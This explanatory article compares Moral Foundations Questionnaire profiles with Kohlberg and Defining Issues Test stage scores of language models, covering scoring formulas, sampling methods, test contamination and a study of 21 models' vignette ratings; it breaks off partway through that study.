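# Moral Foundations Profiles and Kohlberg Stage Scores of Language Models Compared

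## Moral foundations, moral stages, and the difference between content and sophistication

Moral psychologists, who study how people judge right and wrong, have two well-known ways of describing a person's morality. One is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), a 30-item survey that records which of five concerns a respondent counts as moral: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The other comes from Lawrence Kohlberg, who sorted people's justifications for their moral judgements into six stages, from the least to the most advanced. Researchers now give both kinds of test to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The results describe different things, but they are easy to confuse because either can be mistaken for a measure of how moral a model is.

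One of Kohlberg's dilemmas illustrates the difference between content and sophistication. A woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist has discovered a drug that might save her. He charges $2,000 for a small dose, ten times what it costs him. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only about $1,000. The druggist will neither lower the price nor wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks into the store and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked children and adolescents whether Heinz should have done that.

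A child and an adult might both say that Heinz should not steal the drug because stealing is against the law. The child adds only that Heinz will go to jail, while the adult explains that society could not function if everyone broke the law whenever they felt they had a good reason. Their answers have the same content, which is what a judgement appeals to or favours (here, obeying the law). They differ in sophistication, which Kohlberg called structure and which is how complex, general and principled the justification is. Kohlberg would have put the child at Stage 1 and the adult at Stage 4.

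Two people can both answer yes and reason at the same level about different things. The first says that life matters more than property in any society worth having, and that Heinz should do as much for a stranger. Kohlberg scored an almost identical answer from one young man at Stage 5. The second, an invented speaker, starts from loyalty. She says that people choosing what kind of society to live in would want one whose members could count on each other when money and law had failed them. Anyone in Heinz's position therefore owes his wife the drug, and the druggist, as a member of the same town, owed it to her too. She would say this less forcefully about a stranger. Both speakers test the rules of their society against a principle that everyone could share, which is what Kohlberg meant by post-conventional reasoning. Their answers differ in content, since the first is about an individual's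 right to life and the second is about the bond between members of a community.

Loyalty can also take a much simpler form. A typical Stage 3 answer in Crain's *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (1985) is that no husband should sit back and watch his wife die. This answer is based only on what people expect of husbands.

### Kohlberg's six stages

Kohlberg (1971), in *Stages of Moral Development*, grouped the stages into three levels. At the pre-conventional level, right and wrong are labels that powerful people attach to acts, and they matter because they bring reward or punishment. At the conventional level, a person values the expectations of family, group or nation for their own sake. At the post-conventional level, a person looks for principles that hold regardless of which authority or group endorses them.

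| Level | Stage | What makes an act right | A typical answer about Heinz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-conventional | 1. Obedience and punishment | Authorities allow it and no punishment follows | Wrong: people who steal get punished |
| Pre-conventional | 2. Self-interest and exchange | It serves one's own needs, often through a fair deal | Right: his wife may do something for him one day |
| Conventional | 3. Good relationships | It shows good motives towards people close to one | Right: he was a good man who loved his wife |
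| Conventional | 4. Social order | It respects the laws and duties that society depends on | Wrong: his motives were good, but chaos would follow if everyone did it |
| Post-conventional | 5. Social contract and rights | It fits the rights and procedures that any good society needs | Right: laws deserve respect, but her right to live comes first |
| Post-conventional | 6. Universal principles | It follows from principles fair to everyone affected | Right: the druggist would agree if he did not know whether he would be himself or the dying woman |

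The verdicts in the last column are only typical. Kohlberg held that the form of the justification determines the stage, so each stage can support either choice. A Stage 1 child may well approve of the theft because Heinz asked first, did not take anything big and will not get punished. In Crain's parallel example about fighting, one person at Stage 4 condemns it because there would be anarchy if everyone fought, while another at the same stage, from a culture that prizes honour, defends it because society would break down if people let insults pass. Kohlberg used this argument to claim that his stages held across cultures. In his view, children learn different beliefs in different cultures, but their ways of defending those beliefs develop in the same order.

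Vocabulary alone is not enough to identify a person's stage either. People at Stage 4 also talk about a right to life, but they accept it because their religion or society does, and presumably they would drop it if their group ranked property higher. A scorer who relied only on the phrase would place them too high.

Kohlberg's evidence for the sequence began with a study of 72 boys from Chicago, aged 10, 13 and 16, in the 1950s. In early studies that followed the same people over time, some subjects apparently skipped a stage and others moved back to an earlier one. Kohlberg responded by rewriting his scoring manual, which he already thought relied too much on the content of answers. Changing the scoring after unfavorable results invites suspicion, but he and his colleagues built the new manual on seven of the boys and then tested it on 51 others. Over 20 years none of the 51 skipped a stage,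 and only about 6 percent showed signs of regressing. Subjects reasoned at their main stage about two-thirds of the time across nine dilemmas. Stage 5 appeared only in the mid-twenties and stayed rare. Stage 6 hardly appeared, and Kohlberg dropped it from the manual but kept it as a theoretical endpoint.

Kohlberg also claimed that the later stages are better, which is a different kind of claim from saying that they come later. He argued that each stage keeps the insights of the one before and handles a problem that the earlier one could not. Someone reasoning at stage 3 cannot say what happens when everyone with a good motive breaks the law. Someone at stage 4 can, but cannot explain what was wrong with Nazi Germany, which was well organised. Someone at stage 5 can explain it, because that stage includes a standard for judging whole societies.

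The value of a life shows the same progression. It depends on what authorities think at Stage 1, on how useful the person is to oneself at Stage 2, on affection at Stage 3 and on the social order at Stage 4. At Stage 5 it depends on none of these. James Rest, a psychologist in Kohlberg's tradition, added some evidence from experiments in which adolescents heard arguments from different stages. They understood the lower ones but disliked them, and they preferred the highest they heard, whether or not they fully understood it. Crain takes this as a hint that they sensed it was more adequate, though they may just have liked how it sounded.

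### Moral Foundations Theory

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked instead what people moralise about. He describes a 2004 paper with Craig Joseph as the first statement of Moral Foundations Theory. *When Morality Opposes Justice* (Haidt and Graham, 2007) reports that he and Joseph searched existing theories of values, lists of human universals and a description of the social lives of chimpanzees for automatic emotional reactions that appear across cultures. They compared these reactions to taste buds, because everyone has the same few kinds but cultures build very different cuisines on them.

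The theory has five foundations, each with a proposed evolutionary origin. Care grew out of the sensitivity of mammal mothers to the suffering of their young. Fairness came from cooperation between unrelated individuals, which brought with it anger at cheats and gratitude to those who return favours. Loyalty came from life in small bands that had to know who was on their side, and authority from life in hierarchies where those at the top owed protection to those below. Purity began with disgust, a defence against disease, which most societies have extended to sex, food and religious life. (Loyalty was a late arrival: Haidt and Joseph concentrated on four foundations in 2004 and raised the fifth in a footnote.)

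Care and fairness are called the individualizing foundations because they protect individuals. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations. *A Moral Theory of Public Service Motivation* (Wang, van Witteloostuijn and Heine, 2020) explains that they are called binding because they promote duty, order and cohesion, and limit self-expression for the good of a family, team or nation. A respondent's foundation profile is the pattern of their scores on all five foundations.

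Moral foundations profiles differ by politics. Haidt and Graham had 1,613 people rate how relevant 15 considerations were to their moral judgements. The most liberal respondents rated care and fairness far above the other three foundations, while the most conservative rated all five about equally. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) reported this contrast across four studies using several methods.

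The list of foundations has always been open to revision. Fairness at first included concerns about equality, as BYU-Idaho's *Moral Foundations Theory* notes. In 2023 Mohammad Atari, Haidt and colleagues split fairness into equality, where everyone gets the same, and proportionality, where people get what they have earned. Haidt had already proposed liberty, the resentment of being dominated, as another foundation. The 30-item MFQ predates both changes and scores only the original five foundations.

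Moral Foundations Theory also includes Haidt's claim that moral judgements first appear in consciousness as intuitions of approval or disapproval, and that reasoning follows. Lacewing's *Expert moral intuition and its development* sets out the evidence, including a well-known experiment on what Haidt called moral dumbfounding. Subjects considered a case in which siblings had sex once, in secret, using contraception, and neither was harmed. They judged it wrong and then gave reasons, such as birth defects, that the story had already ruled out. When those reasons failed, they kept the judgement. On Haidt's account, most moral reasoning works like this, as a defence of a judgement already made.

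Darcia Narvaez, a psychologist whose views are closer to Kohlberg's, disputes how far this goes. She points out that people can correct their first reactions when they expect to answer for them, and that they often have to weigh conflicting duties. She also cites studies in which post-conventional reasoning predicted attitudes on moral issues in public policy better than political or religious attitudes did, which would be strange if reasoning had no effect. Haidt allows that reasoning sometimes overturns an intuition but thinks this is rare. In 2010 he and Selin Kesebir conceded that the existing evidence was not yet enough to determine the roles of intuition and reasoning. *Moral Foundations Theory Reprise*, a set of course notes, also objects that Albert Bandura's work on moral disengagement, the ways in which people talk themselves out of guilt, suggests that reasoning does at least sometimes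 shape moral judgement.

If Haidt is right, a Kohlberg interview scores the arguments a person gives for a verdict, which may reveal little about why they reached it. The MFQ doesn't measure intuition directly either, because respondents have time to think as they rate how relevant they find abstract statements or how far they agree with them. *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* (van den Berg and Corrias, 2023) finds that general value scores of this kind are at best weakly linked to what people do. Most reviewers think Kohlberg's stages are linked to conduct, but that link is also loose.

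### The quarrel over justice

Haidt and Graham argue that Kohlberg mistook part of morality for the whole. They say his scheme equates moral growth with a growing understanding of justice, and treats respect for authority and the wish for a group's approval mainly as things to outgrow. The psychologist Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that Kohlberg left out care, and the field eventually accepted her point. Haidt and Graham consider even this broader view too narrow, because justice and care both exist to protect individuals. In their account, the field still treated loyalty, respect for elders and bodily restraint as immature morality or mere convention, although most human societies consider them serious moral matters.

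Kohlberg's own wording gives these critics some support. His 1971 description of the conventional level includes loyalty to one's group and its order, and Stage 4 includes showing respect for authority. Two of the five foundations therefore appear in the definitions of the middle stages, while the definition of Stage 6 appeals to justice, equal rights and human dignity. If those definitions guide the scoring, the scale partly measures content, which it was supposed to ignore. The charge also affects how one interprets the cross-cultural data. Crain reports that adults in isolated villages rarely scored beyond Stage 3. Kohlberg's explanation was that their morality works well face to face and meets few challenges. But the villagers may instead have developed ideas about duty and kinship that the interview was not designed to detect.

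The standard Kohlbergian reply is that describing what people value cannot show which reasoning is more adequate. This argument is older than Moral Foundations Theory. Kohlberg and Power (1981) used it in *Moral Development, Religious Thinking, and the Question of a Seventh Stage* against people who ground morality in divine command. They wrote that God's command does not by itself make something right, any more than majority approval in a Gallup poll would. To think otherwise is to derive an "ought" from an "is", which they call the naturalistic fallacy. Likewise, even if every society on earth moralised purity, that would not settle whether an argument from purity is a good one.

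This is correct, but Haidt and Graham had not claimed otherwise. They deny that they want journals to praise ingroup favouritism, and say only that psychologists who leave out the binding foundations have an inaccurate picture of human morality. The reply also creates a problem for Kohlberg, because if facts about what people value cannot settle which reasoning is better, neither can the fact that people reach Stage 5 after Stage 4. He needs a separate argument that the later stages are better, and his is that they take into account more of what matters.

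The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* defends that argument. It concedes that critics who call Kohlberg's standards Kantian or liberal have a point, but argues that comparing one stage with the next requires only the modest assumption that overlooking fewer relevant considerations is better. It adds that arguments from loyalty, friendship and the good of the community survive at the highest stage Kohlberg found. His descriptions play them down because scorers kept confusing neighbouring stages, so the manual had to stress what was new in each.

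If that is right, the invented speaker who defended Heinz out of loyalty could reach Stage 5, and the problem lies more in how Kohlberg described the top of the scale than in the idea of one. But it helped that she asked what society people would choose to live in, because that question already treats a community as something individuals agree to. The anthropologist Richard Shweder, on whom Haidt and Graham draw, describes an "ethic of community" in which families, tribes and institutions have a standing of their own and individuals hold roles within them. Someone who reasons from there might say that a lineage has claims on its members that no agreement created or could cancel. That position can be general, careful and consistent, but it is not obvious where a Kohlbergian scorer would put it.

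### Giving the tests to a language model

To test a model, researchers put the questionnaire or dilemma in a prompt, the text the model responds to. A model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and researchers often repeat it many times and study the average and the spread. They may also ask the model to adopt a persona, such as a political conservative, in which case the score describes the model in that role. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further on how to answer users. This post-training can change both the values the model favours and how it argues for them. On Kohlberg's account, a person at Stage 5 has passed through the four earlier stages. A model does not develop this way, so its stage score describes only the answers it gave.

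## How each score is computed from a model's answers

A foundation profile is computed from ratings of 30 of the 32 items in Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008). In the first half, respondents rate how relevant certain considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, such as whether someone was cruel or showed a lack of loyalty, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In the second half, they rate statements such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn", from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

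Two of the items are unscored and only catch people who are not paying attention. One is whether someone was good at math, and the other is the statement that it is better to do good than to do bad. The other 30 items are split evenly between relevance and agreement, with three of each kind for every foundation. A foundation's score is the sum of its six ratings and ranges from 0 to 30. Studies of models usually divide this sum by six to return it to the 0-to-5 scale.

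The table shows the calculation for an invented set of answers. The last column gives the averages that Graham, Haidt and Nosek reported for politically moderate Americans, converted to the same scale.

| Foundation | Relevance ratings | Agreement ratings | Sum | Mean | Moderate Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4, 5, 5 | 4, 5, 2 | 25 | 4.17 | 3.37 |
| Fairness | 4, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 2 | 24 | 4.00 | 3.42 |
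| Loyalty | 1, 3, 3 | 2, 1, 2 | 12 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| Authority | 2, 1, 4 | 4, 1, 3 | 15 | 2.50 | 2.75 |
| Purity | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 2 | 9 | 1.50 | 2.10 |

A common way to reduce the profile to one number is to subtract the binding mean (loyalty, authority and purity) from the individualizing mean (care and fairness). Here the individualizing mean is 4.08 and the binding mean is 2.00, so the gap is 2.08. For the moderate Americans, the gap is 0.89.

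The gap's one advantage is that it cancels a respondent's tendency to agree with everything, which raises the scores on all five foundations because no item is reverse-scored. But the subtraction also cancels real differences in level. A respondent who answers 5 to every item, treating everything on the list as a moral matter, has the same gap of zero as one who answers 0 to every item, treating nothing on it that way.

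Single items can mislead too. One care item is the statement that it can never be right to kill a human being. A respondent who makes an exception for self-defence will rate it low and lose points on care, which is why the invented respondent has a 2 there. Other items presuppose a human life, with a country whose history one could be proud of or a commanding officer to obey. A model has neither, so it must either answer for an imagined speaker or decline.

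Answers to the two halves of the questionnaire also follow somewhat different patterns. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) got a much better statistical fit to the answers of 464,229 people when they allowed for the two kinds of item.

Researchers sometimes change the original scale. Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, had models play real chief executives and give a reason with every rating. They used an agreement scale from 1 to 6, reported totals from 0 to 30 and then rescaled these to run from 0 to 10. With that agreement scale, a plain sum would run from 3 to 33, so they presumably subtracted 3. Scoring changes like this may account for a half-point difference between two papers.

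### The MFQ-2 and the vignettes

The MFQ-2, the 2023 revision, split fairness into equality and proportionality. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports that its developers gave 50 candidate items to 3,902 people in 19 countries and dropped 14. The remaining 36 cover six foundations. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them from 1 to 5, so a mean of 3 on the new version is not equivalent to a 3 on the old one.

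Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality can reveal a disagreement that the old fairness score hides. Suppose one model scores 4.5 on equality and 2 on proportionality, and another scores the reverse. Their answers differ on what a fair wage is, but averaging each model's two scores gives 3.25 for both. The revision also makes the gap harder to compute, because a researcher has to decide whether to keep proportionality with care on the individualizing side.

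The Moral Foundations Vignettes use concrete cases instead of general statements. Each vignette describes someone breaking the norms of one foundation, and the respondent rates how wrong the behaviour is. To give an invented example, a loyalty vignette might describe a player who tells a rival team about her own team's tactics. The foundation's score is the average rating across its vignettes.

Respondents need some theory of their own morality to answer the MFQ, whereas with the vignettes they only need to judge the act described. A model could rate loyalty as barely relevant in the abstract and still condemn the player. However, vignette scores depend on how bad the described acts are. If the care vignettes involve worse behaviour than the purity vignettes, nearly everyone will score higher on care. A model's score therefore means little without human ratings of the same vignettes.

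### Getting a rating out of a model

People normally fill in the questionnaire once, but a model can fill it in hundreds of times and give different answers, so researchers need a rule for what counts as the model's rating.

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) put each MFQ item in a separate prompt, because a model's earlier answers may influence its later ones if it sees the whole questionnaire at once. They told the model to begin with a whole-number rating from 0 to 5 and then give its reasoning, and a program extracted the rating. They repeated each item ten times and averaged the ratings.

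Asking for the reasons before the rating might produce different ratings. A model produces text from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the rating cannot have influenced it, at least in a model that does not reason privately before answering.

Another option is a majority vote, which uses the most frequent rating instead of the mean. If a model answers 3 six times and 5 four times, the majority vote is 3 and the mean is 3.8. The majority vote ignores the four higher answers, while the mean includes them but suggests that the model leans towards 4, a rating it never gave, so the spread is worth reporting alongside either. Repeating one prompt captures only the randomness in how the model picks its words. A model that gives the same answer ten times might still answer differently if someone rephrased the question.

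Some companies let researchers see the probabilities behind a model's next token, which is a word or part of a word. This makes repeated sampling unnecessary. The model assigns each possible token a raw score called a logit. Write z(n) for the logit of the digit n, and T for the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. The probability of the rating n is then

p(n) = exp(z(n)/T) ÷ [exp(z(0)/T) + exp(z(1)/T) + … + exp(z(5)/T)]

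and the expected rating is

0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5).

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model has a 20 percent chance of answering 3, a 50 percent chance of answering 4 and a 30 percent chance of answering 5. The expected rating is 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.1, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

Temperature can change these results a great deal. Costa and colleagues ran their main tests at 0.1, where the same logits would produce a 4 more than 99 percent of the time, for an expected rating of 4.01. Ten samples would probably all be 4s, and the model would look certain even though its probabilities were fairly evenly spread. Two studies that use different temperatures can therefore report very different consistency for the same model.

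The probability method also has limits. Costa and colleagues could apply it only to OpenAI's models, and they could see only the 20 likeliest tokens. When one of the six digits was missing from that list, they gave it the lowest probability on the list, which made almost no difference to their overall results. A more serious problem is that the formula divides all the probability among the six digits, so a model that would nearly always decline to answer still gets an expected rating, based on the rare cases in which it would comply. Sampling makes refusals visible, but researchers then have to decide how to handle them. Costa and colleagues tried again, and if a model playing a persona still gave no valid rating for some item, they left that persona out of the model's results.

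### The Defining Issues Test

James Rest designed the Defining Issues Test (DIT) in the 1970s as an easier way to collect data on Kohlberg's stages. The original version has six dilemmas, including Heinz's. For each one, respondents choose what the character should do, with "can't decide" as a third option. They then rate the importance of 12 considerations and rank the top four. Most of the considerations represent one of Kohlberg's stages, but respondents do not know which.

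The P-score uses only the ranking. The consideration in first place gets 4 points, and the next three get 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 10. The P-score is the percentage of these points that goes to considerations from Stages 5 and 6. For one story,

P = 10 × (4a + 3b + 2c + 1d),

where a is 1 if the top-ranked consideration is post-conventional and 0 if it is not, and b, c and d do the same for the second, third and fourth. The overall score is the average across stories.

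The real DIT is behind a paywall, so published examples tend to use a dilemma written for *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023). Timmy, a software engineer, discovers a bug that endangers the privacy of many customers, and only he can fix it. Fixing it now would mean missing his best friend's wedding, where he has promised to officiate. The considerations include whether his employer will fire him and whether loyalty to a friend should come first.

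*Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a worked example for one story, in which the respondent ranks considerations from four different stages.

| Rank | Stage of the consideration | Points | Score it counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 4 | P-score |
| Second | 4 | 3 | Maintaining norms |
| Third | 6 | 2 | P-score |
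| Fourth | 3 | 1 | Personal interests |

The P-score is 10 × (4 + 2) = 60. The maintaining-norms score, which counts Stage 4, is 30. The personal-interests score, which counts Stages 2 and 3, is 10.

The name of the last score is a little misleading. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, include concern for people one loves, such as Heinz's affection for his wife, although Khandelwal and colleagues describe the score as a measure of self-centred reasoning. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues merged the two stages because the items behaved as a single factor in adolescents and adults. A respondent moved by love for a spouse therefore gets the same kind of points as one who hopes for a favour in return.

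Ranking the considerations at random produces a P-score well above zero. If four of a story's 12 considerations are post-conventional, a random ranking gives them a third of the points on average, for a score of about 33. Heinz's story has only three, so the average random score is 25 and the highest possible score is 90. Across the nine stories that Tanmay and colleagues used, the average random score is 30.56. They cite human averages of about 20 for junior high school pupils, 30 for senior high school pupils, 40 to 46 for college students and ordinary adults, and 53 to 63 for graduate students. The junior high school pupils score below chance, presumably because they prefer the lower-stage considerations. A model that scores 30 might therefore have preferences like a senior high school pupil's, or it might be ranking at random.

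Shuffling the considerations helps show whether a model picks them by content or by position. Tanmay and colleagues used eight orders of the 12 considerations and all six orders of the three verdicts, for 48 prompts per dilemma. GPT-3, an early model, often picked the considerations in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 regardless of their content, which explains why its score was close to chance.

Some considerations on the DIT do not belong to any stage. A few are meaningless, and a respondent who rates them highly is probably not reading for meaning. This check seems especially useful for language models, because it can detect a model that picks considerations for their wording. Others express hostility to tradition and the existing social order, and researchers normally disregard them. Respondents can rank either kind, so the three scores do not have to add up to 100. If a respondent ranks a meaningless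 consideration first, 40 points are left out of all three scores.

Rest and colleagues later replaced the P-score with an index called N2, which also uses the ratings. The first part of N2 comes from the ranking, much as the P-score does. The second part rises as the respondent rates post-conventional considerations further above personal-interest ones. If two respondents rank the same four considerations in the same order, but one rates all 12 as highly important and the other rates the appeals to personal interest as unimportant, they have the same P-score but the second has a higher N2. Rest and colleagues prefer N2 because it does better on the criteria they use to validate the test, including differences between age groups and gains over time. Tanmay and colleagues asked their models for both ratings and rankings but reported only scores based on the rankings.

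### Assigning a stage to free text

Kohlberg interviewed people about their reasons, and coders used a manual to match the answers to stages. The final manual, from 1987, separates structure from content in four steps. At each step, the coder holds one aspect of the content constant before making the next distinction. According to the manual, even "law and order", which sounds like a definition of Stage 4, is a mixture of structure and content that the coder has to separate.

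Studies of language models tend to use much simpler instructions. The rating guideline in a 2025 EMNLP paper that tests models as teachers has about one line per stage, defining Stage 1 as reasoning based on avoiding punishment and Stage 6 as reasoning based on justice and human dignity. A rater with only these lines could easily place an answer at Stage 6 because it mentions dignity. Kohlberg's coders had to find out why the speaker thought dignity mattered, and an interviewer could ask a follow-up question if the answer was unclear.

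In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, using three versions of the prompt and collecting three responses to each. A model judge, which is a language model that grades other models' answers, then recorded a main stage for each response, its confidence and an explanation. It could add a second stage in borderline cases. The main result for each model is its average stage.

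To check the method, Kasat and colleagues compared three judges, which gave average stages of 5.35, 5.42 and 5.47. Similar averages don't establish that the judges agreed on individual answers. If one judge puts two answers at Stages 5 and 6 and another puts them at 6 and 5, both average 5.5 but disagree about each answer. A better check would compare the judges answer by answer, and compare them with trained human coders. Kasat and colleagues leave the human comparison to future work, and they acknowledge that post-training may have made the judges respond to principled-sounding language.

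In the same study, answers with denser meaning and more complex sentences tended to receive higher stages, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.55. This may be because principled arguments need longer and more complicated sentences, or because the judge scored elaborate prose higher regardless of the argument. Someone could test this by writing the same argument in both plain and elaborate language and checking whether the stage changes.

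Average stages also don't show how the answers are distributed. A model that gives half its answers at Stage 4 and half at Stage 6 averages 5 without giving any Stage 5 answers. Averaging also assumes that the step from Stage 1 to Stage 2 is the same size as the step from Stage 5 to Stage 6, which Kohlberg's theory gives no particular reason to believe.

### Recognising a good reason and producing one

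On the DIT, respondents only have to recognise a good consideration, while in Kohlberg's interviews they have to come up with one themselves. Rest and colleagues compare the difference to remembering an old telephone number, which is much easier if you can pick it from a list of five. They think this is one reason post-conventional reasoning is rare in the interviews but fairly common on the DIT.

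Rest and colleagues also doubt that people can reliably explain their own thinking, because much of what guides a judgement is outside awareness. What interviewees say may also depend partly on who is studying them. They note that Kohlberg's subjects sounded like the philosopher John Rawls, while Carol Gilligan's sounded like feminists. Kohlberg thought the DIT hopelessly mixed content with structure. His objection is fair, because a respondent may rank a consideration first for the value it mentions without following the reasoning it hints at.

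It is unclear how much of this dispute carries over to language models. Models are trained to produce text, so there is no obvious reason why writing an argument should be harder for them than choosing one. Their free-text answers could even receive higher stages than their choices on the DIT would suggest. The human averages also come from people who learned differently than models do. In large samples ranging from junior high school pupils to people with doctorates, education accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the variation in DIT scores. A model that scores as high as a typical graduate student has made similar selections from the list, but that alone does not show that it could defend them.

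Georg Lind, another psychologist who built on Kohlberg's work, developed the Moral Competence Test, earlier called the Moral Judgment Test, which scores how consistently people apply the same moral standard across dilemmas instead of scoring their stage. Rest and colleagues adapted his idea to the DIT by comparing how much a person's ratings vary between types of consideration with how much they vary within each type. Someone who rates all the personal-interest items 1, all the maintaining-norms items 3 and all the post-conventional items 5 is highly consistent, and so is someone who does the reverse. Lind regards this kind of consistency as a sign of moral competence, while Rest and colleagues think it shows only how settled a person is in one way of thinking. For a model, measuring consistency would at least help to distinguish a steady preference from a score that happens to be high on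 average.

### What a profile and a stage score leave out

A foundation profile consists of five scores, and Moral Foundations Theory does not imply that a high score on any of them, such as purity, is better or worse than a low one. A stage score is a single number, and Kohlberg held that higher stages are better. This makes stage scores easy to rank and tempting to use as a measure of quality.

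| | Foundation profile | P-score | Stage assigned to free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model supplies | 30 ratings | A ranking of four ready-made considerations | Its own argument |
| What comes out | Five means from 0 to 5 | A percentage | A stage from 1 to 6, often averaged |
| Is there a top? | No | Yes, between 90 and 100 depending on the story | Yes, Stage 6 |
| What drops out | The reasons behind each rating | The verdict, and which principle the model ranked first | The verdict, and the values the argument appeals to |

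Of the speakers who defended Heinz, one appealed only to what people expect of husbands, one to loyalty as a principle for any society, and one to an individual's right to life. The first two might well give similar ratings to the MFQ's loyalty items, so their profiles could look alike even though their arguments differ greatly in sophistication. The last two could both receive Stage 5, and the score would not show that one cares mainly about loyalty and the other about individual rights.

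None of the scores include the model's verdict. Two models can rank the same four considerations about Heinz and get identical P-scores but disagree about whether he should steal the drug. To show what a model would recommend, researchers have to report its choices separately, as Tanmay and colleagues and Khandelwal and colleagues do.

### Test items in the training data

Much of the text that models learn from comes from the internet, where the MFQ and its scoring key are freely available. A model's training data may therefore include the test, a problem researchers call contamination.

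Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, examined 21 models on four questionnaires, including the MFQ. In one task, they gave a model the questionnaire's name and an item number and asked for the exact wording. They scored each answer by how close it was in meaning to the real item, with 1 being a perfect match. The average for the MFQ was 0.17, and most models scored below the 0.30 that a general description of the relevant foundation would get. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95, but only on the 3 percent of requests it didn't refuse. A model could also do badly on this task despite knowing all the items, if it didn't know their numbers.

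Filling in a missing word was easier. When the most important word of an MFQ item was blanked out, the models supplied it 35 percent of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 81 percent of the time. Some of these words can be guessed from the rest of the sentence, but GPT-4o got only 32 percent right on the same items, which suggests that GPT-5 had memorized at least some of them.

The models scored 0.95 out of 1 at matching items to foundations, where guessing would give about 0.2. Han and colleagues count this as a form of memorisation, but it may just be reading comprehension, since anyone who knows the five foundations could work out that an item about cruelty belongs to care. Either way, a model can usually tell what an item measures. When Han and colleagues asked for an answer that would produce a particular score, the models missed the target by 0.68 points on average, compared with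 about 2.17 for random choices. This shows that models can aim for a score when told to, but not that they do so in an ordinary test.

For stage scores, textbooks and websites describe the Heinz dilemma together with typical responses at every stage, labelled from lowest to highest. A model that has learned from these pages could reproduce a Stage 6 response without reasoning through the dilemma. The six dilemmas that Kasat and colleagues used are all classics, so their study cannot rule this out.

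Tanmay and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by writing four new dilemmas, including Timmy's. In the English results that Khandelwal and colleagues report, ChatGPT's P-score averaged 39.6 on the five original stories and 58.7 on the four new ones. Chance accounts for only about five points of the difference. If familiarity raised P-scores, the original stories should have scored higher, so this is some evidence against a large boost from memorisation. However, the new dilemmas may have made the post-conventional considerations easier to spot. The researchers wrote and classified those considerations themselves, and the new stories lack the originals' record of use with people.

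Contamination should mostly push scores up on a stage test, because the published material makes clear which answers count as advanced. Its effect on MFQ scores is harder to predict, because the MFQ has no best answer. A model might drift towards the profile that the research literature associates with liberals, or towards whatever it has learned that people expect from an AI system. Rewording the items would make remembered answers less useful, but the published human averages were collected with the original wording, so researchers would need to collect new ones before comparing the model with people.

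## What models' foundation profiles show: the tilt toward care and fairness

People tend to put care and fairness first, so a model does not stand out merely because those are its two highest scores. The moderate Americans whose MFQ averages Graham, Haidt and Nosek reported had a gap of 0.89 between the individualizing and binding foundations, and the 1,282 Norwegians in Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, had a gap of 0.94 on the same scale. A model tilts toward care and fairness only if its gap is larger than that of people who answered the same items:

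tilt = (model's individualizing mean − model's binding mean) − (people's individualizing mean − people's binding mean).

A model with a gap of 2.08 has a tilt of 1.19 relative to the moderate Americans, whose gap is 0.89. A model that averages 4.4 on care and fairness and 3.5 on the other foundations also puts care and fairness first, but its gap of 0.9 is about the same as the moderates', so it has almost no tilt.

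### Twenty-one models and an American baseline

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared models with people on 116 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes. Scott Clifford and colleagues had already collected ratings of these vignettes from a nationally representative sample of Americans. The vignettes cover the five original foundations, with purity labeled "sanctity", as well as liberty. In one loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Other vignettes describe people who break only a social norm, such as someone who refuses to replace an old rotary phone.

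The 21 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. They date from 2023 to the first half of 2025 and range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong) in a separate request. Kirgis averaged ten ratings for most models and used token probabilities for xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models.

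For each company p and foundation f, Kirgis then calculated the average difference between the models' ratings and the human ones:

Δ(f, p) = (1/n) × Σ [s(q, p) − h(q)],

where the sum runs over the n vignettes q for that foundation, s(q, p) is the models' rating and h(q) is the average human rating. Suppose people gave two loyalty vignettes 2.0 and 1.6, and a company's models gave them 1.2 and 1.4. The differences are −0.8 and −0.2, so Δ is −0.5, which means the models were more lenient than people.

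On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less severely. The largest difference was on loyalty. General strictness cannot explain this pattern, because a model that rated everything harshly would be more severe than people on every foundation.

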